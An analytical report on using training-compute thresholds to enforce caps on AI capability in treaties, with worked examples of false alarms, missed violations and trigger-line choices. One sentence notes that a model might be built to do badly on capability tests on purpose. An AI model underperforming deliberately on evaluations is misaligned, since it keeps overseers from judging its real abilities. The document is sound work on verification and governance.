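# False alarms and missed violations in AI treaties triggered by training compute

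## How a compute trigger works and the two ways it can be wrong

An AI model acquires its abilities in training, a computation that adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) until they fit a large body of data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A treaty to limit how capable AI models may become could use training compute as its warning signal. Developers would declare how much compute each training run uses, and inspectors would flag every run above a fixed amount, called the trigger line.

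No treaty of this kind is in force, but domestic rules have used compute triggers. A 2023 United States executive order, since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the European Union's AI Act attaches duties to models above 10^25. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, sketches an international version in which the United States and China declare in advance any run above a specified amount of compute and submit it to monitoring. That agreement would only give each side warning of what the other is building. If a treaty instead capped how capable a model may be, the trigger would have to separate permitted models from forbidden ones. It could then raise a false alarm, by flagging a run whose model is under the cap, or miss a violation, by not flagging a run whose model is over it.

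### Why count compute at all

A treaty could instead rely on tests of the models, but *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) lists several difficulties. Testing can start only once there is a model to test, small changes in the wording of a prompt shift the scores, and a poor score does not prove that the model lacks an ability. A developer might also build a model to do badly on purpose. Compute is easier to use because a developer can estimate it before training from the model's design and the amount of training data. Developers have to make this estimate anyway, since a large run ties up tens of thousands of chips.

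Counting training compute is mostly bookkeeping. One Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed, so 10,000 of them would need about a year to reach 10^26. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, describes two ways to calculate the total, one from the hardware and the other from the model's parameters. If the two results disagree, an inspector can ask why. A company that rents out the chips can also confirm the figure without seeing the model. Data and algorithms can't be checked in these ways, so *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) bases its schemes for checking AI agreements on physical hardware.

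A compute trigger is useful only if training compute is related to capability. The link comes from scaling laws, which are measured patterns in how a model's prediction error falls as its compute, data and parameters grow. Practical abilities follow the same trend, but less smoothly. For example, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, reports that early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored near zero on arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, at which point scores jumped.

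Erben and colleagues think the link between training compute and capability has weakened, because developers now also gain capability by letting models reason longer when they are used and by training them on data that other models generate. They advise regulators to use a compute threshold to pick out the ten or twenty most advanced models, not to track a fixed level of capability over time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also accepts compute only as an easy first screen. A treaty that caps capability does track a fixed level, so it uses compute for the purpose Erben and colleagues think it serves worst. Such a treaty could still work, but that depends heavily on how large the errors are.

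Developers could also lie. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that no existing rule comes with an independent technical check that reported compute is accurate or that developers have disclosed every run. We make the generous assumption here that such checks exist and work, so that every run is declared and every declared figure is true. The only remaining source of error is then how capable a model a given amount of compute can produce.

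### From a cap on capability to a line on compute

The same compute yields different capability in different hands. Let C be a run's training compute and e the developer's efficiency, meaning how much capability the developer gets from a given amount of compute, as a multiple of what the median developer gets. Then

E = C × e

is the run's effective compute, and it can stand in for capability. A developer with an efficiency of 3 who uses 10^25 FLOP ends up with the model that a median developer would get from 3 × 10^25.

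Suppose the treaty caps E at 10^26. A developer of median efficiency reaches the cap at a declared compute of exactly 10^26. A developer three times as efficient reaches it at about 3.3 × 10^25, and one with a third of the median efficiency can use almost 3 × 10^26 without exceeding it. Inspectors learn C from the declaration, but they don't know e. To set a threshold on C alone, the drafters must assume a value for e and divide the cap by it. If they assume the median, any developer more efficient than that can exceed the cap without being flagged. If they assume the efficiency of the most efficient developer imaginable, ordinary developers will be flagged while they are still far below the cap.

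Heim and Koessler recommend that regulators not write the rule in terms of E, even though doing so would avoid the guess. Effective compute depends on a measure of performance, and researchers have not agreed on which measure to use or when in a model's life to apply it. The figure also becomes available only after training, and publishing it could expose a company's algorithmic secrets. So a treaty may well define its cap in effective compute, but the alarm has to be based on C.

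Efficiency depends on the model's architecture, the quality of its data, and the refinements made after the main training run, which Heim and Koessler estimate can be equivalent to up to 5 to 20 times more compute. It also changes over time. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the compute budget about every nine months. At that pace, a given capability needs one sixteenth of the original compute after three years. A treaty would therefore have to specify which year's median developer it means and revise the trigger line often. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper on pausing AI development, proposes giving regulators the power to make such revisions. These would account for changes over time but not for differences between developers at any one date, whose size has to be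 measured.

### Four outcomes and a curve

Engineers working on radar and sonar during and after the Second World War met the same problem of sorting real signals from noise that resembles them, and signal detection theory grew out of their work. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, give a short modern account. Each case yields some amount of evidence, and the observer answers "signal" whenever the evidence passes a chosen criterion. In the treaty the evidence is declared compute, the criterion is the trigger line, and the signal is a model over the cap. That gives four outcomes:

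| | Model over the cap | Model under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Run flagged | hit | false alarm |
| Run not flagged | missed violation | correct pass |

The hit rate is the share of over-cap runs that inspectors flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of under-cap runs that they flag.

An invented example shows how false alarms and missed violations are linked. It has a hundred training runs, twenty at each of five sizes: 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.6 and 3.2 times 10^26 FLOP. At every size, five developers have an efficiency of one third, ten have an efficiency of 1 and five have an efficiency of 3. If the cap is an effective compute of 10^26 FLOP, forty-five of the models are over it and fifty-five are under, but inspectors see only the size of each run.

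| Trigger line (× 10^26 FLOP) | Hits | Missed violations | False alarms | Correct passes | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 20 | 25 | 0 | 55 | 44% | 0% |
| 1.0 (assumes the median) | 35 | 10 | 5 | 50 | 78% | 9% |
| 0.6 | 40 | 5 | 20 | 35 | 89% | 36% |
| 0.33 (assumes the most efficient) | 45 | 0 | 35 | 20 | 100% | 64% |

Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold gives a curve called the receiver operating characteristic. Random flagging would give a straight diagonal, and a perfect test would reach the top left corner, where the hit rate is 100% and the false-alarm rate is zero. As the threshold falls, each additional violator caught comes with more false alarms. Lowering it from 2.0 to 1.0 catches fifteen more violators and adds five false alarms, while lowering it from 1.0 to 0.33 catches ten more and adds thirty.

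Moving the line cannot reduce both false alarms and missed violations, because a lower line flags more violators and more compliant developers, while a higher one flags fewer of both. Information about developers' efficiency can reduce both errors. Suppose inspectors could identify the twenty-five most efficient developers but knew nothing else about anyone. They could apply the 0.33 line to that group and the 1.0 line to everyone else. They would then catch all forty-five violators with only five false alarms, a much better result than any single line in the table gives. If they could also identify the least efficient group, they could avoid those five false alarms too.

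A hit rate alone is therefore weak evidence of a treaty's quality. Skinner and Giesbrecht raise the same problem in research on human attention, where a change in detections may come from sharper discrimination or only from a shifted criterion. Similarly, an inspectorate that reports catching more violators might just have lowered its threshold.

### When violators are rare

Nearly half of the runs in the invented case break the cap, which would be unusual under a real treaty. If most developers comply, the most important measure is precision, the share of flagged runs that are over the cap. With the same 45 violators but ten times as many compliant runs, in the same mix of sizes and efficiencies, the hit and false-alarm rates would not change, but precision would fall. The 1.0 line would produce 35 hits and 50 false alarms, lowering its precision from 88% to 41%. The 0.33 line would produce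 45 hits and 350 false alarms, lowering its precision from 56% to 11%.

The best-known treatment of this effect is the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), which considers a hypothetical test that is more accurate than any real polygraph in the field and has its threshold set to catch 80% of liars. If 10,000 criminal suspects take the test and half are guilty, it flags 4,800 people, of whom 4,000 are guilty. If 10,000 government employees take it and ten are spies, it flags 1,606 people, of whom eight are spies. The results differ because of the base rate, the share of guilty people among those tested. Across the cases it calculated, the council found that the base rate affected the ratio of false to true positives far more than the test's accuracy or the choice of threshold did.

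The council advised setting a lenient threshold where guilt is rare and a suspicious one where guilt is common. It thought a lenient test might still deter spies if they were somewhat unsure where the threshold was. This advice is not simple to apply to a treaty, because a treaty's trigger is public. An efficient developer who wants to break the cap can stay just below the trigger.

The choice of which runs to count also needs care, because thousands of small training runs fall far below any plausible line, and counting them as correct passes makes the false-alarm rate look tiny. Adding 945 such runs to the original hundred lowers the false-alarm rate at the 1.0 line from 9% to 0.5%, even though the same runs are flagged. Precision does not change, so it still shows how often flags are wrong.

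Even precision can't be measured without agreeing on what counts as a violation. The council heard that 85 of the first 2,000 employees in one polygraph programme gave suspicious readings, and that all 85 then admitted to some minor lapse. Examiners counted these as successes, but if the purpose was to find spies, all 85 were false alarms. An inspector who finds sloppy records at a flagged AI project, but a model under the cap, will likewise be tempted to count the flag as a success.

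### What a flag sets off

The figures so far count errors without pricing them, and the price of a false alarm depends on what happens next. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, stops at detection and leaves the response unspecified. There are at least four quite different responses:

- a question, which the developer might answer by sharing test results in private;
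- an inspection, which costs time and may expose secrets unrelated to the treaty;
- a public accusation, which is hard to withdraw and may change how the accused state behaves, as formal models of accusation explore;
- a halt to the run, which imposes the full penalty on a developer who may have done nothing wrong.

The great advantage of the milder responses is that a later step can correct a false alarm. The National Research Council's comparison is with airport X-rays, where a search of the bag clears up a false alarm but nobody searches a bag that the machine passed. This favours a low trigger line, as long as the second check takes little effort.

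States often resist the inspections needed to check an alarm. Daley recounts that in early 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors could also use any visit to spy. Daley interprets both numbers as political judgements about how much doubt each government could accept. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests. An annual quota near either number would be too small to resolve the 395 flags at the 0.33 line in the enlarged example, or even the 85 at the 1.0 line.

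In the same example, moving from the 1.0 line to the 0.33 line catches ten more violators and adds 300 false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a missed violation does more than about thirty times the harm of a false alarm. That condition is easy to meet if a flag leads only to a letter asking questions, but if a flag stops the run, the drafters would have to believe that one missed violation is worse than halting thirty lawful projects. Heim and Koessler argue similarly that regulation should attach milder and more provisional requirements to cruder measures, and that a developer who turns out to pose little risk should be able to get out of those requirements.

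## How much capability the same compute buys: evidence from 809 language models

Real models differ in efficiency by more than the ninefold range in the invented example, where developers had efficiencies of one third, 1 or 3. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They worked out how much compute, release date and developer each contributed to the differences in test scores. They wanted to know whether leading companies have private techniques that others lack, but their results also show how wrong a treaty inspector who knows only a model's training compute can be about its capability.

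### How the study separates efficiency from compute

Most of the 809 models come from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for anyone to download. Mertens and colleagues added closed models, such as OpenAI's, from other lists. They calculated training compute as six operations per parameter for each token of training data, where a token is a word or part of a word. They measured capability by each model's score, corrected for lucky guesses, on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects.

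Scores can't rise above 100%, so ten extra points are harder to gain near the top than in the middle. To allow for this, the researchers converted each score y into log-odds, ln(y / (1 − y)), which is 0 for a score of 50%, 1 for 73% and 2 for 88%. They then fitted this equation:

log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log10(compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

Ten times the compute adds 0.79, enough to raise a score from 50% to 69%. The period effect measures progress shared by the whole field in each of three periods, which last from nine months to a year. Each of the ten main developers has its own effect, while smaller developers are placed in three groups, each with a single effect. The model effect is whatever compute, period and developer leave unexplained.

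Dividing an effect by 0.79 converts it to powers of ten of compute. Microsoft's effect is about 1.41, and 10^(1.41/0.79) is about 61, so its models score as well as models for which a small developer used about 61 times as much compute. This is efficiency as the treaty defines it, except that the comparison is with a small developer instead of the median one.

Nvidia and Microsoft are tied at the top, and the Chinese company DeepSeek is the lowest of the ten, at 2.3. Shared progress raised efficiency 7.5-fold between the first period and the last. The model effects also vary widely. Among the main developers' models, the one at the 90th percentile gets 41 times as much from its compute as the one at the 10th. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, the gap is 186-fold.

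The 41-fold gap remains after the equation removes the average differences between companies, so it lies mostly between models from the same company. This weakens the remedy in the invented example, where inspectors avoided most errors by identifying the most efficient developers. An inspector who knew every company's record would still not know how well a company's next model will turn out, and the company itself may not know until the training run is well under way.

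### From a 41-fold gap to a spread of 0.63

Working out a trigger line requires a standard deviation. Suppose that efficiency is log-normal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The 90th and 10th percentiles of a bell curve are 2.56 standard deviations apart, and log10(41) is 1.61, so

spread = 1.61 / 2.56 = 0.63 powers of ten.

If efficiency follows a bell curve on a log scale, one standard deviation is a factor of 10^0.63, or about 4.3. Roughly two thirds of models then have between 1/4.3 and 4.3 times the median efficiency, and one in ten has more than 6.4 times, so a trigger line depends heavily on the chosen quantile. Two percentiles aren't enough to tell whether the extremes also follow the bell curve, and a worst-case assumption depends on those extremes.

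The true spread may be smaller than the measured 0.63. Test scores are noisy, and a model built for writing code can do badly on a general exam but still write code well. The compute figures also contain errors. Companies seldom publish the size of their closed models, so those figures are outsiders' estimates. For models adapted from an existing one, the researchers often had to use the compute of the original. The equation turns every such error into an apparent difference in efficiency. Inspectors with truthful declarations would avoid the errors in compute but not the problems with test scores. If noise of all kinds made up half of the variance, the true spread would be 0.63/√2, or about 0.45.

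The spread may also be larger than 0.63 powers of ten, because the regression removes differences between developers, while a single trigger line applies to all of them. The ten published developer effects have a standard deviation of about 0.46 powers of ten. Adding the two variances gives a combined standard deviation of √(0.63² + 0.46²), or about 0.78. This figure is rough because the effects for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are very uncertain.

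The sample contains only released models, so it misses methods that companies keep secret. It also leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and have since become the most capable models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, lists an estimate that early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold efficiency gain on science and mathematics tests. Part of that gain comes from compute used to run the model, which a trigger based on training compute doesn't count.

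| Basis | Gap between 90th and 10th percentiles | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the measured variance is noise | 14-fold | 0.45 |
| As measured, without developer effects | 41-fold | 0.63 |
| Developer effects put back | about 100-fold | 0.78 |
| Mathematics test, without developer effects | 186-fold | 0.89 |

Mertens and colleagues suspect that some developers trained their models specifically for mathematics, which would widen the differences between models in that subject. If a treaty capped one narrow, dangerous ability, compute might likewise be a poorer guide to that ability than it is to general ability.

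### Whether the spread is smaller at the frontier

A treaty would probably set its cap near or above the level of the most capable models, where the study's results look more encouraging. Mertens and colleagues attribute to compute 77% of the performance of Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, and 88% of the performance of GPT-4.5, the best of the last. These shares might mean that a compute trigger would make few errors at the frontier, but they don't establish it.

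Compute explains so much because it grew by a factor of nearly 5,000 between those two models, far more than even a 41-fold difference in efficiency. But a treaty's compute threshold must separate training runs that may differ in compute by only a factor of three or ten, and over that range efficiency can easily matter more than compute.

In the same comparison, the model effect was 1.3 log-odds lower for GPT-4.5 than for Llama 2, equivalent to a roughly fortyfold loss of efficiency relative to each company's other models. Some of this loss may reflect an error in GPT-4.5's compute figure, which is an outside estimate. If the true figure were a tenth as large, the loss would be about fourfold.

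There are better reasons to expect a smaller spread among the largest runs. Experiments cost less on small models, and Mertens and colleagues found that companies with smaller models tended to be more efficient, although the relationship was not statistically significant. Data quality may also matter less at large scale. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) suggests that a small model needs carefully chosen text because it has little capacity, while a large one can train on a lot of mediocre text without harm. Companies also have a strong reason to avoid untested methods when a single run is very expensive.

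One result points the other way. When Mertens and colleagues split the main developers' models into a smaller and a larger half, ten times the compute added 1.10 log-odds in the smaller half but only 0.47 in the larger, so a lead of one point in log-odds is worth about 8 times the compute among small models and nearly 140 times among large ones. Errors in the estimated compute of closed models would also flatten the slope, and may explain part of this difference. The larger half has only 61 models, too few to settle the matter, and a drafter who assumed a much smaller spread at the frontier would be relying on plausible reasoning more than on data.

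### How fast efficiency improves

The estimate of field-wide progress cited earlier, a doubling every nine months, equals about 2.5 times a year. Other estimates range from 1.57 to about 60 times a year, largely because researchers have measured different things.

One approach is to infer the rate from released models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single capability scale and assumed that

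capability = k × ln(compute) + b,

where b stands for the quality of a model's methods and data. They took k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, since within a generation the recipe stays the same and only the size changes. Any further rise in capability must then come from b. On average, b rose fast enough to cut the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold a year. The result is very sensitive to k. The Llama 2 value, 0.20, implies a gain of about 4 times a year, and the Llama 3.1 value, 0.12, implies about 20.

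A 2026 essay in Epoch AI's newsletter reviews this and similar studies and gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The guess covers all of training, including the refinements after the main run, which most studies capture poorly. The essay acknowledges that the evidence is weak. An earlier paper by the same author assumed that every lab has equally good methods at any given date, which the differences between developers contradict. A critic cited in the essay says the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than that paper estimated.

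The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superhuman AI. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) takes a series of capability levels, finds the models that set a new record for reaching each level with the least compute, and fits a line through the records for each level. The weighted average of the slopes implies that the compute needed to reach a given level falls by a factor of about 60 a year, while the median implies a factor of 16. The slopes vary widely, and Epoch AI points out that one implies a factor of 30,000 a year. The paper's forecast for the following year was a factor of about 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

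This method tracks record-holders, and records can fall without any progress because more models come out. With a spread of 0.63, the most efficient of a hundred models should be about four times as efficient as the most efficient of ten. Once a strong model exists, developers can also train a smaller one on its outputs, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for about 3% of the training compute. Researchers usually leave the teacher's compute out of the smaller model's total, and a treaty would need a rule on whether to include it.

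Controlled experiments give much lower figures. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without the main inventions of the past decade. Most inventions improved efficiency less than twofold, and their combined gain was smaller than the product of their separate gains. The large exception was the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its advantage over the older LSTM design grew with compute, from about 8-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. Extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023, all the gains since 2012 come to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1 times a year. For a run of 10^16 FLOP, the total might be 20-fold.

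Patel and Han ran a similar experiment with the published model designs and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP per run. They found a 1.57-fold gain per year, most of it from better data.

| Source | What it measures | Gain per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | small models trained with each year's public designs and data | 1.57 | 1.49 to 1.65 |
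| Gundlach and colleagues | old and new designs retrained, then extrapolated to 2023 budgets | 2.1 | none given |
| Ho and colleagues | released models at the frontier of capability | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Epoch AI | one author's judgement, covering all of training | 10 | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI | least compute needed to reach a fixed capability | 16 to 60 | 2 to 200, around a forecast of 20 |

The interval in the first row is narrow because it comes from a controlled experiment, which doesn't make the estimate more certain for frontier models. Patel and Han acknowledge that their runs were too small to show gains that appear only at scale, and neither experiment tested the refinements made after the main run. The observational studies include more of what developers actually do, but methods improved as compute grew, so the two effects have to be separated. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence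 Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) combined four estimates, one of them for the cost of running models, into a single rate for a model of AI research. The result was about 2.5 times a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5.

For a treaty with a fixed cap, the relevant rate is how fast the compute needed for a particular capability falls among the most efficient developers, and MIRI estimates nearly that. Its estimate is probably too high for a world in which the treaty works, because developers would have no over-cap models to distil except any that predated the treaty. Gundlach and colleagues add that limits on compute may also slow the improvement of methods if the big gains come only with bigger runs.

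Gains that depend on scale also conflict with the formula E = C × e, which treats efficiency as the same multiplier for runs of every size. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) relies on the same assumption and acknowledges the evidence against it. If efficiency grows with the size of the run, an inspector who measured a developer's efficiency on small test runs would underestimate what a large run could produce.

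Yearly progress and the spread among developers are both multiples of compute, so they can be compared directly. At Epoch AI's best guess of 10 times a year, the median developer gains 1.6 standard deviations each year, so an average developer next year would have ranked at about the 94th percentile this year. At 2 times a year, the median takes about two years to move one standard deviation, and at 50 times it takes four and a half months. Drafters can respond by lowering the compute threshold, but *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain AI, warns that this has a limit. If progress continues, developers could eventually train dangerous models on clusters too small for anyone to monitor.

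## A worked treaty: one cap and three trigger lines

Drafters can calculate a trigger line from the cap, the spread in efficiency, and how efficient a developer they want to guard against. This example treaty has an invented cap and two hundred invented training runs. Only the spread in efficiency, 0.63 powers of ten, comes from real models, which Mertens and colleagues compared.

### From a chosen quantile to a trigger line

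A run breaks the cap when its compute multiplied by the developer's efficiency is larger than the cap. In logarithms the multiplication becomes a sum:

log10 C + log10 e > log10(cap)

Suppose again that log10 e follows a bell curve. The median developer has an efficiency of 1 by definition, so the curve centres on zero, and its standard deviation is the spread. The drafters choose a quantile, which is the share of developers they assume to be no more efficient than the figure behind the line. The normal score z expresses that share as a number of standard deviations above the median. A developer exactly at the chosen quantile has log10 e = z × spread, and so reaches the cap at a declared compute of T, where

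log10 T = log10(cap) − z × spread.

With a cap of 10^26 and a spread of 0.63, the formula gives these trigger lines:

| Chosen quantile | z | log10 T | Trigger line (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 26 | 10^26 |
| 90% | 1.28 | 26 − 0.81 = 25.19 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 26 − 1.47 = 24.53 | 3.4 × 10^24 |

The 99% line is 29 times lower than the central one for the same cap. No line covers the worst case, because a bell curve has no upper end, so a drafter who wanted to cover every conceivable developer would have to flag everything. Basing the line on the most efficient model on record doesn't solve this, since a single outlier would then set the line for everybody.

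Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, when they tried to estimate the best test score a model can reach with a given amount of compute. They found outliers in every model family, so they fitted a curve to the 98th percentile of scores instead of the maximum, using about 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026. At 10^24 FLOP, the curve is at 56% on MMLU-Pro and 54% on MATH Level 5.

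Drafters could use such a curve instead of assuming a bell curve. If the treaty defined its cap as a test score, they could look up the compute at which the 98th-percentile model reaches that score and put the line there. This is an advantage at high quantiles, where the bell curve is only a guess, because a sample of several thousand models includes a fair number in the top 2%. But the curve describes the models in the sample, most of which have openly published parameters. Zhang and colleagues warn that an underrepresented family of models could score above the curve at the same compute.

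### Two hundred declared runs

Suppose developers declare 200 runs in the treaty's first year, most of them small. The table shows how likely a run of each size is to produce a model over the cap.

| Declared compute (FLOP) | Runs | Chance of being over the cap | Expected number over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24.25 | 80 | 0.3% | 0.2 |
| 10^24.75 | 60 | 2.4% | 1.4 |
| 10^25.25 | 40 | 11.7% | 4.7 |
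| 10^25.75 | 15 | 34.6% | 5.2 |
| 10^26.25 | 5 | 65.4% | 3.3 |
| All | 200 | | 14.8 |

For example, a run at 10^25.25 is 0.75 powers of ten below the cap. It breaks the cap only if the developer's efficiency exceeds 10^0.75, or about 5.6. That threshold is 0.75/0.63 = 1.19 standard deviations above the median, and 11.7% of a bell curve lies beyond it. The counts include fractions of a run because they are averages over many hypothetical repeats of the same year.

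The example's counts, 60 models above 10^25 FLOP and five above 10^26, are fairly close to real ones. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reports about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 and two above 10^26 in April 2025. Its median forecasts for the end of 2028, without a treaty, are 165 and 81.

More than three quarters of the expected violators declare less than 10^26 FLOP. Each of those runs is individually less likely to break the cap than one of the five largest, but there are 195 of them. The central line therefore performs badly:

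| Chosen quantile | Runs flagged | False alarms | Missed violations | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 1.7 | 11.5 | 65% |
| 90% | 60 | 46.9 | 1.6 | 22% |
| 99% | 120 | 105.4 | 0.2 | 12% |

To check the 90% row, note that the line at 10^25.19 lies just below the forty runs at 10^25.25. Inspectors flag those forty and everything larger, which makes 60 runs. The expected number of hits is

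40 × 0.1169 + 15 × 0.3457 + 5 × 0.6543 = 13.13.

The other 46.87 flags are false alarms. Of the 14.77 expected violators, 1.64 go unflagged, and precision is 13.13/60, or 22%.

Moving from the central line to the 90% line adds fewer than five false alarms for each additional violator caught. Moving on to the 99% line adds about 41, because the 90% line already catches almost all the violators and the next sixty runs are nearly all lawful. The exact figures depend on how the example groups its runs. If the forty runs at 10^25.25 had been slightly smaller, at 10^25.15, the 90% line would have flagged only twenty runs. Run sizes in a real list of declarations would be spread more evenly, but developers might well cluster just below a published line.

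### How far over the cap a missed violator can go

In the table, every missed violation counts the same, whether the model is slightly over the cap or far beyond it. A developer at the 95th percentile of efficiency is 1.645 standard deviations above the median and gets about 11 times as much from its compute as the median developer (10^(1.645 × 0.63)). It can declare just under 10^26 FLOP and train a model with an effective compute about 11 times the cap without setting off the central line. The median developer would gain roughly the same factor in a year from better methods alone, at Epoch AI's best guess for the pace of progress.

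The same developer can reach only 1.7 times the cap if it stays just under the 90% line. Just under the 99% line, it reaches about a third of the cap and breaks no rule. A lower line therefore limits the size of violations as well as their number. Of the 11.5 violating runs that the central line misses in the example, about three use more than three times the cap. The 90% line misses an average of only 0.2 runs that large.

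### Better knowledge or a bolder quantile

A diplomat faced with 105 false alarms will probably propose a higher line, which would reduce false alarms but miss more violations. Only better evidence would reduce both errors. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) gives the example of a radiologist who recommends further examination whenever the chance of breast cancer is at least 5%. This catches 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly alarms 20 of every 100 healthy women. Lowering the threshold to 2% catches 95 of every 100 cancers but wrongly alarms 50 of every 100 healthy women.

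In the treaty, better evidence means a smaller spread. Suppose the spread were 0.3 instead of 0.63, so that one standard deviation was a factor of two instead of 4.3. The 99% line would rise to 2 × 10^25, and the same 200 declarations would give these results:

| Spread | Chosen quantile | Runs over the cap | Runs flagged | False alarms | Missed violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 99% | 14.8 | 120 | 105.4 | 0.2 |
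| 0.63 | 90% | 14.8 | 60 | 46.9 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 99% | 7.3 | 20 | 13.0 | 0.2 |

The smaller spread removes 92 false alarms and doesn't change the number of missed violations. Using the 90% line with the old spread removes 59 false alarms but misses another 1.4 violators. Lowering the quantile can remove as many as 92 only if it goes below about 88%. The line then flags at most the 20 largest runs and misses at least 6.3 of the 14.8 expected violators.

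This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of better knowledge. In the last row, only half as many runs break the cap because the developers themselves have become more alike, but learning more about existing developers wouldn't change how many of their runs break it. A fairer test keeps the population spread at 0.63 and assumes that inspectors can predict each run's efficiency with a remaining uncertainty of 0.3. They then give each run its own 99% line, lower for developers they expect to be efficient and higher for the rest. On average, this flags 47 runs, with 32 false alarms and 0.1 missed violations. That is still fewer of both errors than with the 90% line shared by all runs, an improvement that changing the quantile alone can't achieve.

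Such knowledge would be hard to get. Reducing the uncertainty from 0.63 to 0.3 means explaining 1 − (0.3/0.63)², or 77%, of the variance in log efficiency. A company's record would not be enough, because the measured spread is mostly between models from the same company. Inspectors would need information about the particular run, such as its data and design, or a second test for flagged runs.

### What the choice of quantile says about harm

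Choosing a quantile fixes how bad we take a missed violation to be compared with a false alarm. Let M be the harm of a missed violation, A the harm of a false alarm, and p the probability that a run of a given size is over the cap.

1. If inspectors flag the run, the expected harm is (1 − p) × A. If they let it pass, the expected harm is p × M.
2. They should flag the run when p × M is the larger of the two. Since p rises with declared compute, there is a single best line, and at that line p × M = (1 − p) × A.
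3. At a trigger line set for quantile q, only developers more efficient than that quantile break the cap. Their share is 1 − q, so p = 1 − q.
4. Substituting gives (1 − q) × M = q × A, and therefore M/A = q/(1 − q).

So the central line is right for someone who thinks a missed violation is just as bad as a false alarm. The 90% line implies that it is 9 times as bad, and the 99% line 99 times. Drafters who pick 99% because it sounds prudent are accepting that 99-to-1 ratio, whether or not they would defend it.

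Medical statisticians use the same relation to find out what patients want. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, consider a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* gives the example of a 5% threshold, which makes an untreated disease 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. That would correspond to the treaty's 95% line.

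Vickers and colleagues also score a test by its net benefit, which counts the hits and subtracts the false alarms after weighting them by their relative harm. For the treaty, net benefit is hits − false alarms × (A/M), in units of violators caught. Applied to the 200 runs, it gives:

| M/A | 50% line | 90% line | 99% line | Flag all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | −33.7 | −90.9 | −170.5 |
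| 9 | 3.1 | 7.9 | 2.8 | −5.8 |
| 99 | 3.3 | 12.7 | 13.5 | 12.9 |

Each line is best at the harm ratio it implies, as the proof requires. In the bottom row, where a missed violation is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, flagging every run is almost as good as the 99% line and better than the 90% line. At that ratio, the treaty gains very little from having a trigger line and might as well inspect everyone.

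The proof does not need the bell curve, only a correct figure for the share of developers above the assumed efficiency. It does need several other assumptions, and some of them are doubtful:

- Every missed violation does the same harm. If a model 11 times over the cap is much worse than one slightly over it, the best line is lower than the formula suggests.
- Harms add up, so the hundredth false alarm costs the same as the first. An inspectorate with staff for thirty visits a year would not find this true.
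- Efficiency has the same distribution at every run size, and developers don't choose the size of a run in the light of their own efficiency.
- Both harms have the same baseline.

The last condition is easy to get wrong. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) shows that the best decision depends on a single number derived from the four costs, provided that being wrong always costs more than being right. It also gives a banking example in which plausible costs contradict each other because they are measured from different baselines. In the treaty, suppose an inspection costs 1 unit whatever it finds, and an undetected violation costs 100. Catching a violator still requires an inspection, so M is 100 − 1 = 99, and the 99% line is exactly right. If a flag comes too late to undo most of the damage, M is much smaller, because it measures only what the flag prevents.

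The harm ratio also seems to make the rarity of violations irrelevant, which conflicts with the standard rule in signal detection theory. As Swets and colleagues set it out, the best threshold is the point at which the slope of the receiver operating characteristic equals

(share of cases under the cap / share over the cap) × (A/M).

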